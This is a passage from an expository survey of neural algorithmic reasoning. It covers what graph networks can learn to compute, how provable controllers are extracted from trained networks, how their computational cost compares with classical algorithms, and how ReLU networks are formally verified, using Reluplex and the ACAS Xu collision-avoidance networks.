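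PageRank, which scores web pages by the links between them, does not have this restriction. Each round changes the scores less than the previous one, by a factor called the damping factor. At a damping factor of 0.85, 29 rounds bring every score within 0.01 of its final value on a graph of any size. A network with a fixed number of rounds can therefore approximate the complete algorithm, which it cannot do for Bellman–Ford.

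### What standard message-passing networks cannot compute

Training cannot prevent some failures. A message-passing network gives the same output to any two nodes with identical features and identical surroundings in the graph. In a ring of six nodes joined by edges of length 1, all the nodes look the same if the input does not mark the source. The network must then give them all the same distance, although the true distances from the source range from 0 to 3. In experiments by Wittig and colleagues on 64-node random graphs, networks had an error score of 0.97 without a marked source and about 0.004 with one.

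The total length of a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of edges that connects all the nodes, is harder still. For example, consider two graphs that each have six nodes and an edge between every pair. In the first, the edges around a six-node ring have length 1 and all others have length 10. In the second, the edges of length 1 form two separate triangles. Every node in both graphs has two edges of length 1 and three of length 10, so a standard network cannot distinguish the graphs. The minimum spanning tree has length 5 in the first graph and 14 in the second, where a long edge must join the triangles. Wittig and colleagues prove that marking a single node does not solve this problem in general, but a more expressive design based on marking nodes does.

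Plain sums cause a different problem. A network that sums its messages can count a node's neighbours, and in a graph where every pair of nodes has an edge, that count grows without limit as the graph grows. If the network's outputs can change only at a limited rate relative to the distance between graphs, such graphs of different sizes must be some minimum distance apart, so no finite training set comes close to all of them. The covering argument then fails, but this does not prove that such a network could never learn the task.

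### A smaller training set for shortest paths

For Bellman–Ford, Wittig and colleagues replace the enormous cover with K + 1 path graphs. They also replace the count of non-zero weights used by Nerem and colleagues with a weighted sum of the weights' absolute values, so gradient descent can directly optimize the loss in the theorem. For any ε below one half, a network whose loss is within ε of the minimum computes every K-round distance x to within ε(x + 1). With ε = 0.01, a distance of 50 is off by at most 0.51.

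When all edge lengths are whole numbers, rounding this approximation to the nearest whole number gives the exact answer if the error is below one half. With ε = 0.001, this works for every distance up to 498.

The theorem requires a network with exactly K rounds and only one number in each aggregated message. The penalty and the edge lengths in the training graphs also grow exponentially with K, which could make training difficult for long routes. Wittig and colleagues tested networks with two and three rounds. When they compared penalties, the theorem's penalty kept the error score at about 0.003 on graphs of 64 to 1,024 nodes, against about 0.006 with an ordinary penalty on absolute sizes. Like Nerem and colleagues, they do not prove that gradient descent will find suitable weights.

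### Learning instructions instead of whole runs

A different approach trains the network on an algorithm's individual instructions and then runs it repeatedly. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, from researchers at the University of Waterloo, does this with nodes whose states consist entirely of bits. One part of the state holds the node's own data, and another holds messages. Each instruction is one training example and has the form "if these bits have this pattern, set those bits".

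Suppose two connected nodes each hold a bit and must compute whether both bits are 1. One instruction makes each node copy its bit into its own slot in the message section. The nodes then exchange messages, which fills both slots at both nodes. Another instruction writes a 1 in the answer bit if both slots contain a 1.

The slots prevent messages from mixing. If every node has at most D neighbours, each node has at most D² others within two steps, so D² + 1 slots are enough to give different slots to any two nodes that share a neighbour. The designers fix this exchange in advance, and the network learns only what each node does with its own bits.

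The network still has to generalize, because it is trained on one instruction at a time but must combine instructions when it runs the algorithm. If a node's state has ten blocks of bits with four possible patterns each, there are 40 single-block examples but 4¹⁰, or about a million, combined states. The theorem shows that training on the single-block examples is enough for the network to produce the correct result on every combination.

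The proof relies on the neural tangent kernel, a theory of extremely wide networks. In the limit of infinite width, a trained network's output follows a bell curve over the random starting weights, and the theory gives a formula for the average. The researchers prove that this average is on the correct side of zero for every output bit. They then train many networks from different starting weights, average their outputs and convert each result to 0 or 1, which removes small errors before they can affect the next round.

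Averaging makes mistakes rare with a modest number of networks. Suppose the standard deviation of a single network's output is ten times the distance of its mean from zero. The average of N networks then has the wrong sign with probability at most e^(−N/200). About 5,500 networks are enough to keep the chance of any mistake across a billion bit decisions below one in a thousand. A billion times as many decisions would need about 9,700.

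Unlike the theorems about low training loss, this theorem covers what gradient descent finds, but only for infinitely wide networks. It applies to any algorithm in which nodes compute locally and exchange messages in rounds, provided each node has a limited number of neighbours and a fixed amount of memory. With enough networks, the probability that the algorithm runs without error can be as close to 1 as desired. A separate theorem for Bellman–Ford allows up to 2ˡ − 1 nodes if the variables have l bits, so 20 bits are enough for about a million nodes.

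The experiments used finite networks and only the simplest of the algorithms, message flooding, in which a message spreads from node to node until every node has it. On all trees with seven nodes, accuracy rose to 100% as the researchers averaged over more networks. In theory, thousands of networks are needed even with fewer than ten message bits or ten neighbours per node, but the experiments needed far fewer. For breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman–Ford, the researchers checked that the instructions were correct but lacked the resources to train the networks.

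### Learning from a record of actions

Papazov and colleagues avoid the obstacle in Gold's theorem by training the network on records of a working program's actions, without giving it any instructions. The program moves around a grid of cells, like a person doing sums on squared paper. At each step it reads the symbol in its cell, writes a symbol there, then moves to a neighbouring cell or stops. What it does next also depends on its internal state, which is one of 11 for binary addition. The network receives each symbol read, symbol written and move, but never the internal state.

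The network has to learn its own internal states. It keeps a list of numbers, h, and has three tables of weights, A[x], B[x] and C[x], for each symbol x it can read. It multiplies h by A[x] to get the next h. The largest entry of B[x] · h determines what it writes, and the largest entry of C[x] · h determines where it moves. The grid can grow as needed, so the network never has to store a long number in h.

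These small networks worked on numbers far longer than any in training. Papazov and colleagues tried nine combinations of training length and learning-rate schedule for each task. The table shows how many of the nine worked on the longest numbers tested, including numbers made of one repeated digit.

| Task | Training records | Longest training numbers | Weights | Longest test numbers | Successful combinations |
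|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 891 | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 8,227 | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 5,280 | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 162,108 | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

All nine binary addition networks correctly added random 5,000-digit numbers, but four failed when the numbers were made entirely of ones. Adding two such 5,000-digit numbers takes 50,070,010 steps, and a successful network gets every step right.

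Papazov and colleagues also trained a network to act as a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a universal one can run any program written on its grid. The network, which has 4,335 weights, learned from 75 records of five programs running on inputs of at most five symbols. It then ran those programs and five new ones correctly on every test input of 500 symbols.

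The training records alone don't determine the algorithm. Papazov and colleagues constructed a 14-state controller for binary addition that takes the same actions as the correct program on all numbers up to three digits, but stops too early on longer ones. Some of their larger networks had enough capacity to learn this faulty version, yet most of those networks learned a rule that still worked at 5,000 digits. Gradient descent seems more likely to produce the better rule here, but nobody has proved why.

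### From the network to a provable controller

To get a proof, Papazov and colleagues extract a simpler program from the trained network. They run the network on sample inputs and record h at every step. They then group values of h that lie within a set distance of each other into one state, and the recorded steps become arrows between states. If two values in the same state lead to different actions, the procedure halves the distance and starts again. For binary addition, 100 sample runs produced a controller with 22 states, twice as many as in the program that generated the training data.

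They prove the two programs equivalent by pairing their states. Suppose both programs have the same grid, are in the same cell and have states that form a valid pair. They then read the same symbol. If the tables show that they also write the same symbol, make the same move and arrive at another valid pair, they still match after that step. Since they match at the start, they match at every step. For the 22-state controller, this takes 50 single-step checks, which a program carries out.

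Those 50 checks are enough only if they include every situation that can arise with numbers of any length. The proof shows that they do by using a fact that stays true throughout the addition. The program takes digits from the second number one at a time, starting on the right, and adds each to the first number in the correct column. After k digits, the first number has increased by exactly the value of the last k digits of the second. For 11 + 10 in binary (3 + 2 in decimal), the running total starts at 3, stays at 3 after the first digit, and becomes 5 after the second.

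Papazov and colleagues give eight proofs of this kind, covering controllers for binary and decimal addition and multiplication, and for the universal machine. The proofs show that the extracted controllers are correct on every valid input, in the same sense as a textbook algorithm. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the proofs, and the researchers checked them.

The trained network is a different program from the controller extracted from it, and the network's guarantee is conditional. One sufficient condition is that no further run of the network on any valid input would change the extracted graph. The graph for binary addition stopped changing after the fourth of 100 sample runs. The graph for decimal multiplication was still changing shortly before the 1,870th of 2,000 runs, so the evidence that it meets the condition is weaker. No finite number of runs can prove the condition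 in either case.

Another condition applies to a version of the network whose tables contain probabilities. Extra training pushes these probabilities towards 0 and 1, and the extracted controller simply takes the most likely option in each column. The network behaves identically if

μ > ε + 2ρ

where μ is the smallest lead that any correct action has over its nearest rival, ε limits how far h can ever stray from a single state, and ρ limits rounding errors in the scores. The hard part is to prove one value of ε for runs of every length.

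Almost exact tables don't guarantee that a network will run an algorithm correctly. In the trained arithmetic networks, the largest probability in every column was within about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ of 1. If each step moved that much weight to wrong states and none of it returned, half the weight would be in wrong states after about 5.8 million steps. The longest additions tested take 50 million steps. Some of the weight may well return, but a proof would have to show that it does. The simplest solution is to run the extracted controller instead of the network.

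### Proofs about the trained network itself

An older method avoids this gap by clearing the network's memory. Neural programmer-interpreters, which Reed and de Freitas introduced in 2015, run a program by calling smaller programs from a fixed library. Papazov and colleagues recount that Cai, Shin and Song trained them in 2017 on recursive programs, which handle a small part of the input and then call themselves on the rest. For example, a recursive program for adding two numbers can add one column and then call itself on the remaining columns.

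The network starts every call with a fresh internal state, so small errors cannot build up from one call to the next. Each subprogram also handles only a finite number of possible situations, so researchers can run the trained network on all of them and use induction to extend the result to inputs of any length. Cai and colleagues used this method to obtain proofs for addition and several sorting tasks, after training the addition network on 200 records with numbers of at most three digits. However, the training records must show which subprogram calls which and when each one returns.

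Discrete neural algorithmic reasoning applies a similar principle to networks that work on graphs. It restricts each node to a finite set of states, as in the redesigned insertion-sort network. If the network also receives only a finite set of comparison results, its whole rule is a finite table, which anyone can compare with the algorithm's rule entry by entry.

### Writing the algorithm into the weights

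People can also set the weights themselves, as in the hand-built Bellman–Ford network described earlier. Papazov and colleagues show how to do this for any controller with finitely many states. Each state corresponds to one position in h, which contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros. A controller that tracks whether it has read an even or odd number of ones, for example, needs two positions. Its table for the symbol 0 leaves h unchanged, and its table for the symbol 1 swaps the two entries:

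A[0] = (1 0 / 0 1), A[1] = (0 1 / 1 0)

If we start from (1, 0), which means "even", the string 1, 0, 1 leads to (0, 1), then (0, 1), then (1, 0). The result is correct for strings of any length, because multiplying and adding zeros and ones in this way causes no rounding errors, even at the lowest precision.

A hand-built network may also retain some of the advantages of a trained one. In *Probing the foundations of neural algorithmic reasoning*, an undergraduate dissertation at the University of Cambridge, Ong (2023) tested Veličković and Blundell's objection that reducing each road to one number creates a bottleneck, and found evidence against it on a synthetic dataset. Networks trained to imitate an algorithm did not overcome the supposed bottleneck. Ong suggests that the real limitation is having only one copy of the algorithm, and reports that running several copies in parallel removed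 the performance problem while keeping the algorithm's guarantees. This is only one dissertation, but it weakens a main reason for accepting an approximate copy.

### How much of the algorithm do people supply?

All of these methods need a correct way to compute the answers before training begins. They differ in how much else they need.

| Method | Supplied in advance | Left to training |
|---|---|---|
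| Nerem and colleagues | The minimum, the message-passing structure, the number of rounds and special training graphs | Which few weights to use, and their values |
| Wittig and colleagues, general theorem | A suitable type of network, a limit on how fast the algorithm's output changes and a cover of all inputs | How to compute the answers |
| *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* | Every instruction, the layout of the bits and the exchange of messages | How to apply instructions in combination |
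| Neural programmer-interpreters | The program's actions and the structure of its calls | Which action or call comes next in each situation |
| Papazov and colleagues | The grid and a record of a working program's actions | The internal states and the rules for changing them |
| Weights set by hand | Everything | Nothing |

The networks of Papazov and colleagues must learn internal states that nobody labelled, but the proof comes after training, from a comparison with an existing program. The general theorem of Wittig and colleagues requires less knowledge of the algorithm's steps, but it gives only an approximation and needs a training set that may be impossible to build.

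Running the original algorithm is easier than any of this, so a trained copy makes sense mainly as part of a larger network, which is also how Nerem and colleagues suggest using theirs. In that setting, the guarantee holds only if the engineers freeze the copy's weights and the rest of the system supplies inputs that meet the theorem's conditions. If end-to-end training changes those weights, the engineers have to show again that the theorem applies.

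## How much more computation does a network need?

Even a network that provably runs an algorithm usually does far more arithmetic than the algorithm. The difference can grow with the input, so that doubling the input might double the algorithm's work but quadruple the network's. There is also a constant factor, because the network performs thousands or millions of multiplications for each simple step of the algorithm, whatever the input size. Training requires further computation, done once before the network gives its first answer.

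*GATNextHop* (Chou and Potika, 2026) compares the time two methods take to find shortest routes on a laptop processor. One is Dijkstra's algorithm, which is faster than Bellman–Ford but requires edge lengths of zero or more. The other is a message-passing neural network that uses attention to pick the next node on the route. On the layouts of 180 real internet providers' networks, Dijkstra's algorithm took a median of 0.01 milliseconds. The neural network took 0.61 milliseconds and picked the right node 84.6% of the time. On the largest layouts, with about 150 nodes, Dijkstra's algorithm took 0.08 milliseconds and the neural network took 2.54. The ratio between the two times fell as the graphs grew, so Chou and Potika suggest that the neural network might have an advantage on larger graphs, but they did not test any.

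The comparison may even understate how much computation the network needs. Its most useful input was a score for how often each node lies on the shortest routes between other nodes. The usual way to calculate this score exactly is to run a shortest-path algorithm from every node.

### Sorting 64 numbers

For sorting, we can estimate the gap by counting operations. Suppose a message-passing network imitates insertion sort on 64 numbers. It has one node per number, each node's state is a list of 128 numbers, and every node sends a message to every node, including itself. The network inserts one item per step, so it runs for 63 steps. Suppose also that each message requires multiplying one state by a 128-by-128 table of weights, which takes 16,384 multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition). Ignoring everything else the network does, the total is

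63 · 64² · 128² ≈ 4.2 billion multiply-adds

Insertion sort needs at most 63 + 62 + … + 1 = 2,016 comparisons, about two million times fewer than the network's multiply-adds. A real program also has to move items and keep count, but even at ten instructions per comparison, it does about 200,000 times fewer operations than the network. A network that multiplied by the table once per node instead of once per message would need less computation, but still 66 million multiply-adds.

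The gap also grows with the length of the list. For n items, the network sends n² messages in each of n − 1 steps, while insertion sort makes at most n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. In that worst case, the network does 32,768 · n multiply-adds for each comparison insertion sort makes, or about 33 million for a list of 1,000 items.

Connecting every pair of nodes also uses a lot of memory. On a graph of 1,600 nodes, one round of such messages fills 1.3 gigabytes if each number takes four bytes. If each node had only ten incoming edges, the messages would fill about 8 megabytes. Minder, Grötschla and colleagues (2023) therefore built *SALSA-CLRS*, a version of the CLRS benchmark that keeps only the graph's own edges, which let them test networks on graphs 100 times the training size. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) reports that two networks for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the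 shortest round trip through a set of towns, needed 20 and 64 gigabytes for 1,000 towns. A table of all the distances between those towns takes about 8 megabytes.

### Why parallel algorithms suit networks better

A message-passing network updates all its nodes in every step, but a sequential algorithm performs only one operation at a time. *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution* (Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković, 2023) measures the network's efficiency by dividing the algorithm's number of operations by the number of node updates. If an algorithm takes C operations, a network with n nodes executing one per step makes n · C updates, so at most 1/n of them do useful work, or 1 in 64 for a network with 64 nodes. The network must also learn to keep idle nodes' states unchanged and ignore the messages they receive, so more can go wrong in training.

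Odd-even transposition sort keeps most of the nodes busy. In odd rounds it compares the first item with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. In even rounds it compares the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on. It swaps any pair that is in the wrong order. The list 4, 3, 2, 1 becomes 3, 4, 1, 2, then 3, 1, 4, 2, then 1, 3, 2, 4, and then 1, 2, 3, 4. A list of n items takes at most n rounds. For 64 items, the algorithm makes 2,016 comparisons in 64 rounds, whereas bubble sort can need 2,016 steps to make the same number.

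Engelmayer and colleagues trained a network on this algorithm in less than a quarter of the time they needed for bubble sort. A standard message-passing network's score on 64-item lists rose from 34.5% to 52.4%, although results varied widely between runs. For finding strongly connected components, a partly parallel algorithm more than halved the training time and raised the score from 34.0% to 75.0%. Engelmayer and colleagues caution that efficiency and accuracy are only loosely related.

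Their sorting network still connected every pair of nodes because of how it represented the order of the items. The algorithm needs messages only between neighbours, or 126 per round instead of 4,096. A network that sent only those messages would use about 132 million multiply-adds, 32 times fewer than the estimate above but still about 65,000 per comparison.

Not every algorithm has a good parallel version. Depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before backing up, is a standard example when the order of visits matters. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that many problems in mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and decision-making also need long chains of dependent steps. A language model can carry out such a chain by writing its steps down, but it must then run the whole network for every token.

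### Adding two 20-digit numbers

Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* puts the computation for generating a token at about two operations per active parameter, meaning each weight the model uses for that token. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 200 billion operations per token. The sum of two 20-digit numbers has at most 21 digits, or seven tokens at three digits each. Writing the answer then takes about 1.4 trillion operations, not counting those needed to read the question or the extra operations for attention.

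An ordinary 64-bit processor can store each number in two machine words and add the numbers with two instructions, so the model does about 700 billion times as many operations. If the numbers arrive as text, a program can add them digit by digit in a few hundred instructions, and the ratio is still in the billions. A reasoning model that writes 1,000 tokens of working before it answers does another 200 trillion operations.

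The model does not use less computation on easy problems. *Towards Sustainable NLP* (2025) compared tasks of very different difficulty with the same input and output lengths and found that their energy use differed by less than 1.3%.

Comparing energy use gives a smaller ratio than comparing operation counts. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 0.15 joules per token in ordinary conversation for a model with 32 billion parameters, running on a recent graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does thousands of calculations at once. At that rate, seven tokens would take about one joule. A processor core that draws 10 watts and runs a billion instructions per second uses 20 billionths of a joule for two additions, about 50 million times less. The energy ratio is smaller because GPUs use far less energy per operation than this core.

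Long calculations also require more computation per token, because ordinary attention reads all the earlier tokens for each new one. Writing T tokens takes about T²/2 reads. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) avoids this growth with a form of attention that looks up a single matching entry, as in a dictionary. Brösamle proves that a transformer of this kind can simulate an ordinary computer, and that the number of tokens per instruction depends on the computer's word size but not on the length of the calculation. Each token still requires a pass through all the parameters. In language modelling, the larger models tested only matched ordinary transformers about half their size.

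*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer with a built-in computer that runs C programs for millions of steps in seconds. A single ordinary processor core runs millions of instructions in about a millisecond.

### What batching recovers

A computer often spends more time fetching a network's weights from memory than calculating with them. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) calculates the effect for a language model on an ordinary processor. Each weight takes up half a byte and is used in two operations for each token, a multiplication and an addition, so the processor performs four operations per byte. It could perform 20 in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so four-fifths of its capacity goes unused. Generating tokens for five users at once would use its full capacity, because each fetched weight would be used for all five.

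Batching means processing several users' requests together. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches on GPUs can cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five, but each user waits longer for each token. Long answers limit the gain because the stored states of earlier tokens take up memory, which leaves room for fewer users in a batch.

For small networks, the main delay can be launching the GPU's operations. *Neuro-Inspired Inverse Learning for Planning and Control* (2026) puts the launch time at about 10 microseconds per operation. At one nanosecond per comparison, insertion sort on 64 numbers takes about 2 microseconds, so it would finish before the GPU had started its first operation. The 63-step sorting network would spend at least 630 microseconds on launches, compared with about 85 microseconds on arithmetic if the GPU does 10¹⁴ operations per second.

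Sorting thousands of lists together would spread the launch time across them, but the arithmetic would still take about 40 times as long per list as insertion sort on one core. A GPU can also run a classical sorting algorithm on thousands of lists at once.

Better software can also reduce running time. Message passing collects data from scattered places in memory, which GPUs do slowly. *NuGNN* (2026) reports that converting a graph network for nuclear reactions to an optimised format cut its running time from 19.3 to 1.9 milliseconds. A plain layered network took 0.1 milliseconds on the same task.

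### When training pays for itself

If training takes time T, and each answer takes time a with the classical method and b with the network, the network makes up its training time after T/(a − b) answers. In a finance example from *Multi-Period Martingale Optimal Transport* (2026), a classical solver took 4.7 seconds per problem and a network took 2.94 milliseconds, a speedup of about 1,600 times. Training took 9.6 hours, or 34,560 seconds, so the network makes up that time after about 7,400 problems, or just over a week at 1,000 problems a day.

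Chou and Potika's network trained in under four minutes, but it is slower than Dijkstra's algorithm on every graph size they tested, so using it would never make up for the training time.

Training a leading language model takes about 10²⁶ operations, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). The model in the addition example could generate 500 trillion tokens with the same amount of computation. Only part of the training computation should be attributed to arithmetic, since the same training also produces the model's other abilities.

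### When a network is faster

Neural networks have the most to offer when the exact method is very slow. *Learning to Configure Computer Networks with Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Beurer-Kellner, Vechev and colleagues, 2022), the router-configuration paper mentioned earlier, uses a neural network in place of a solver that searches for settings satisfying every requirement. Parts of this problem are NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every case. The researchers stopped the solver after 25 minutes and ran the neural network up to four times per task, keeping its best result. Each row of the table covers eight real network layouts.

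| Layouts | Requirements | Solver's average time | Neural network's average time | Neural results that met every requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 18 nodes | 2 | 18 s | 0.7 s | 7 of 8 |
| Up to 18 nodes | 16 | over 1,400 s | 2.9 s | 1 of 8 |
| 39 to 153 nodes | 2 | over 1,300 s | 24 s | 7 of 8 |
| 39 to 153 nodes | 16 | over 1,500 s | 88 s | 2 of 8 |

The speedup of 490 times comes from the second row, where the network met every requirement on only one layout. The network's average of over 90% of requirements met is also less impressive because random settings met 80% to 87% in a related test. But across all 72 tasks, the network found a fully correct configuration for 40, while the solver finished only 26 within the time limit. A simulation can identify which of the network's configurations are fully correct. The solver's advantage is that if it finishes, its answer always meets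 every requirement.

A network can also do better than an algorithm on typical inputs. He and Vitercik (2025), in *Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, studied problems such as vertex cover, which asks for a set of nodes that touches every edge and has the smallest total weight. A classical approximation algorithm always finds a set with at most twice the minimum weight. He and Vitercik trained a network on the steps of such an algorithm and on the best solutions to small problems, and it found better solutions than the algorithm on several tasks. They prove that some parameter values make the network reproduce the algorithm and its guarantee, but not that training finds them. A simple repair step ensures that the network's set touches every edge, but no theorem limits the set's total weight.

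Other networks are faster than exact algorithms but give approximate answers. *Graph Neural Networks for Scalable and Transferable Node Centrality Approximation* (2026) ranks nodes by how often they lie on shortest routes. On graphs of 1,000 nodes, its network took 0.15 seconds, against 14.6 seconds for an exact calculation. The reported rank correlation of 0.82 means the network put roughly 9% of node pairs in the wrong order. The exact calculation used NetworkX, a Python library, and a faster implementation would narrow the gap. *Graph Neural Networks for Travel Distance Estimation and Route Recommendation* (2025) reports a tenfold speedup over Dijkstra's algorithm on graphs of 20,000 nodes, though the distances are approximate and the loading time is longer.

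Such speedups depend heavily on which method the network is compared with. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) examined 76 papers whose networks outperformed a standard numerical method at solving equations for fluids and similar systems. Many of the papers had used slow or unsuitable methods for the comparison. A follow-up in *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024) estimates that if the 76 papers had compared their networks with the best numerical methods, 55 would have reported that the network was slower and four that the speeds were similar.

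Some designs gain speed and remain exact. Learned indexes can save time or memory in database lookups. *Learning-Augmented Scalable Linear Assignment Problem Optimization via Neural Dual Warm-Starts* (2026) uses a network to give an exact solver a better starting point, and the network takes less than 7% of the running time on the largest problems.

He and colleagues want researchers to check whether a neural version's running time, counting both training and use, grows no faster than the original algorithm's. If it grows faster, they want some advantage to justify the extra computation, such as better approximations or a lower average running time. The fully connected sorting network's work grows faster than insertion sort's even without counting training, as n³ rather than n². The version that connects only neighbours matches insertion sort's growth but does about 65,000 multiply-adds per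 comparison. Growth rates leave out such constant factors, so it matters that He and colleagues also ask for measured running times, training computation and failure rates.

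## Can a finished network be verified?

Network verification takes a trained network with fixed weights, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. It either proves that the property holds for every input in the set or finds an input that violates it. The proof doesn't depend on the training process, so it can cover a network that learned a shortcut as well as one that follows a known algorithm.

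Algorithmic tasks such as sorting or finding shortest routes suit verification because they have a full specification, which covers every valid input. Image classifiers lack one because nobody can write down exactly which grids of pixels show a stop sign. Researchers therefore usually verify a weaker property of these networks called local robustness, which means that the network gives the same label to every image that differs only slightly from a chosen one. A proof of local robustness for one photograph of a stop sign doesn't cover other photographs of stop signs.

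Most verifiers work on a network with a fixed number of inputs, so a proof for lists of 16 numbers doesn't extend to lists of 17. For inputs of unlimited length, Yang and colleagues' undecidability theorem rules out a general verification method for the transformers it covers.

### A network with one ReLU

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the usual name for the function that replaces negative values with zero. The formula a + ReLU(b − a) gives exactly the larger of a and b. Suppose that training produced a slightly different multiplier:

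y = a + ReLU(1.01b − a)

This network is not exact, since a = 0 and b = 1 give 1.01. But we can try to prove that its error never exceeds 0.01 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1.

Interval arithmetic tracks the lowest and highest value that each part of the formula can take. Here 1.01b − a lies between −1 and 1.01, so the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1.01. Adding a gives a range of 0 to 2.01 for y. This range is correct but too wide to be useful, because y never exceeds 1.01. For y to reach 2.01, a would have to be 1 outside the ReLU and 0 inside it. Interval arithmetic allows this because it doesn't track that both are the same number.

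Splitting on the ReLU gives a much better result:

- If 1.01b ≤ a, the ReLU returns 0 and y = a. In this case b is no larger than a, so the answer is exactly right.
- If 1.01b > a, then y = 1.01b. This is greater than a and at least b, so it is not too low. It exceeds b by 0.01b, which is at most 0.01, so it exceeds the larger input by at most 0.01.

These two cases cover infinitely many inputs. If the inputs can go up to 1,000, the same argument gives an error bound of 0.01 · 1,000 = 10, and a = 0 with b = 1,000 reaches that bound. The bound of 0.01 therefore holds only for the region used to derive it.

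### Bounds, splits and constraints

Verifiers for larger networks use more refined versions of both steps. Bound propagation carries limits on each unit's value from layer to layer. Instead of plain intervals, many tools use linear formulas in the inputs. For example, when x lies between −1 and 1.01, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

ReLU(x) ≤ 1.01 · (x + 1) / 2.01

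Putting x = 1.01b − a into this formula gives

y ≤ 0.498a + 0.508b + 0.502

so y is at most about 1.51. This is tighter than 2.01 because the two occurrences of a partly cancel, but it is still well above the true maximum.

If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, a branch-and-bound verifier splits the problem in two, either by fixing the sign of one ReLU's input or by cutting the input region in half. It then calculates new bounds for each part and continues until it has proved the property on every part or found a violation.

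Constraint solving searches for an input that violates the property. Once we fix which ReLUs return 0 and which return their input, the network is linear, and the simplex algorithm can determine whether a violating input exists. But a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ such combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, extended the simplex algorithm to avoid most of these splits. Their method lets a ReLU's input and output disagree for a while and repairs them as it goes. One of their examples has two ReLUs:

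y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The solver checks whether any x between 0 and 1 makes y at least 0.5. It starts with every variable at 0 and sets y to 0.5, which requires one ReLU to output 0.5. It therefore raises that ReLU's input to 0.5, then x to 0.5. The other ReLU's input becomes −0.5, which matches its output of 0, so the solver has found the solution x = 0.5 without splitting.

In Katz and colleagues' experiments with aircraft networks, Reluplex split on a ReLU only after repairing it five times, and splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others. They also gave Reluplex and five general-purpose solvers eight simple questions, with a limit of four hours per question. Reluplex answered all eight, taking 2 to 93 seconds on each, and the best of the other solvers answered three.

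### Why no known method is always fast

Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues prove this by turning 3-SAT, a logic problem, into a network. A 3-SAT problem consists of clauses with three conditions each, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is false". Solving it means deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies at least one condition in every clause.

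If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check the example clause:

c = 1 − ReLU(1 − (x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃)))

If at least one condition holds, the sum in the inner brackets is 1 or more, so the ReLU returns 0 and c = 1. If none holds, the sum is 0 and c = 0. The network adds up the values of c for all n clauses. Some input makes the total n if and only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and no fast solver for 3-SAT is known.

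The property must also exclude inputs such as 0.5, which represent neither true nor false. The formula Katz and colleagues give for this accepts 0.5, but the theorem still holds because another formula works. The property can require x − ReLU(2x − 1) to equal 0, since this expression is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive between them.

Proof time depends heavily on the size of the input region. For one aircraft network and one starting point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that changing every input by up to 0.01 never changed the advice. For changes of up to 0.1, the proof took 14,560 seconds, or about four hours.

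### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers used an optimisation method to compute a table that gives the best advice for each combination of sensor measurements. The table takes more than 2 gigabytes, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks as a prototype replacement that needs less than 3 megabytes.

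Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, known as the intruder, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. The choice among the 45 networks depends on the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine. The network scores five options, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

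Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the 3/n rule, even that many independent tests without a failure would only support a failure rate of at most one in 500,000. Katz and colleagues instead used Reluplex to check ten properties over whole regions of inputs.

| | Property | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
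| 2 | In the same situations, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| 3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| 4 | The same, if the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly | 42 | Proved for all |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
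| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is that or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |
| 9 | If an intruder is nearby, the advice is "strong left" even after "weak right" | 1 | Proved |
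| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |

The verification took about ten days of computing, excluding the cases that timed out. Katz and colleagues considered the violations of property 2 acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8 was a real fault. It confirmed that the network disagreed with the original table, as simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain it.

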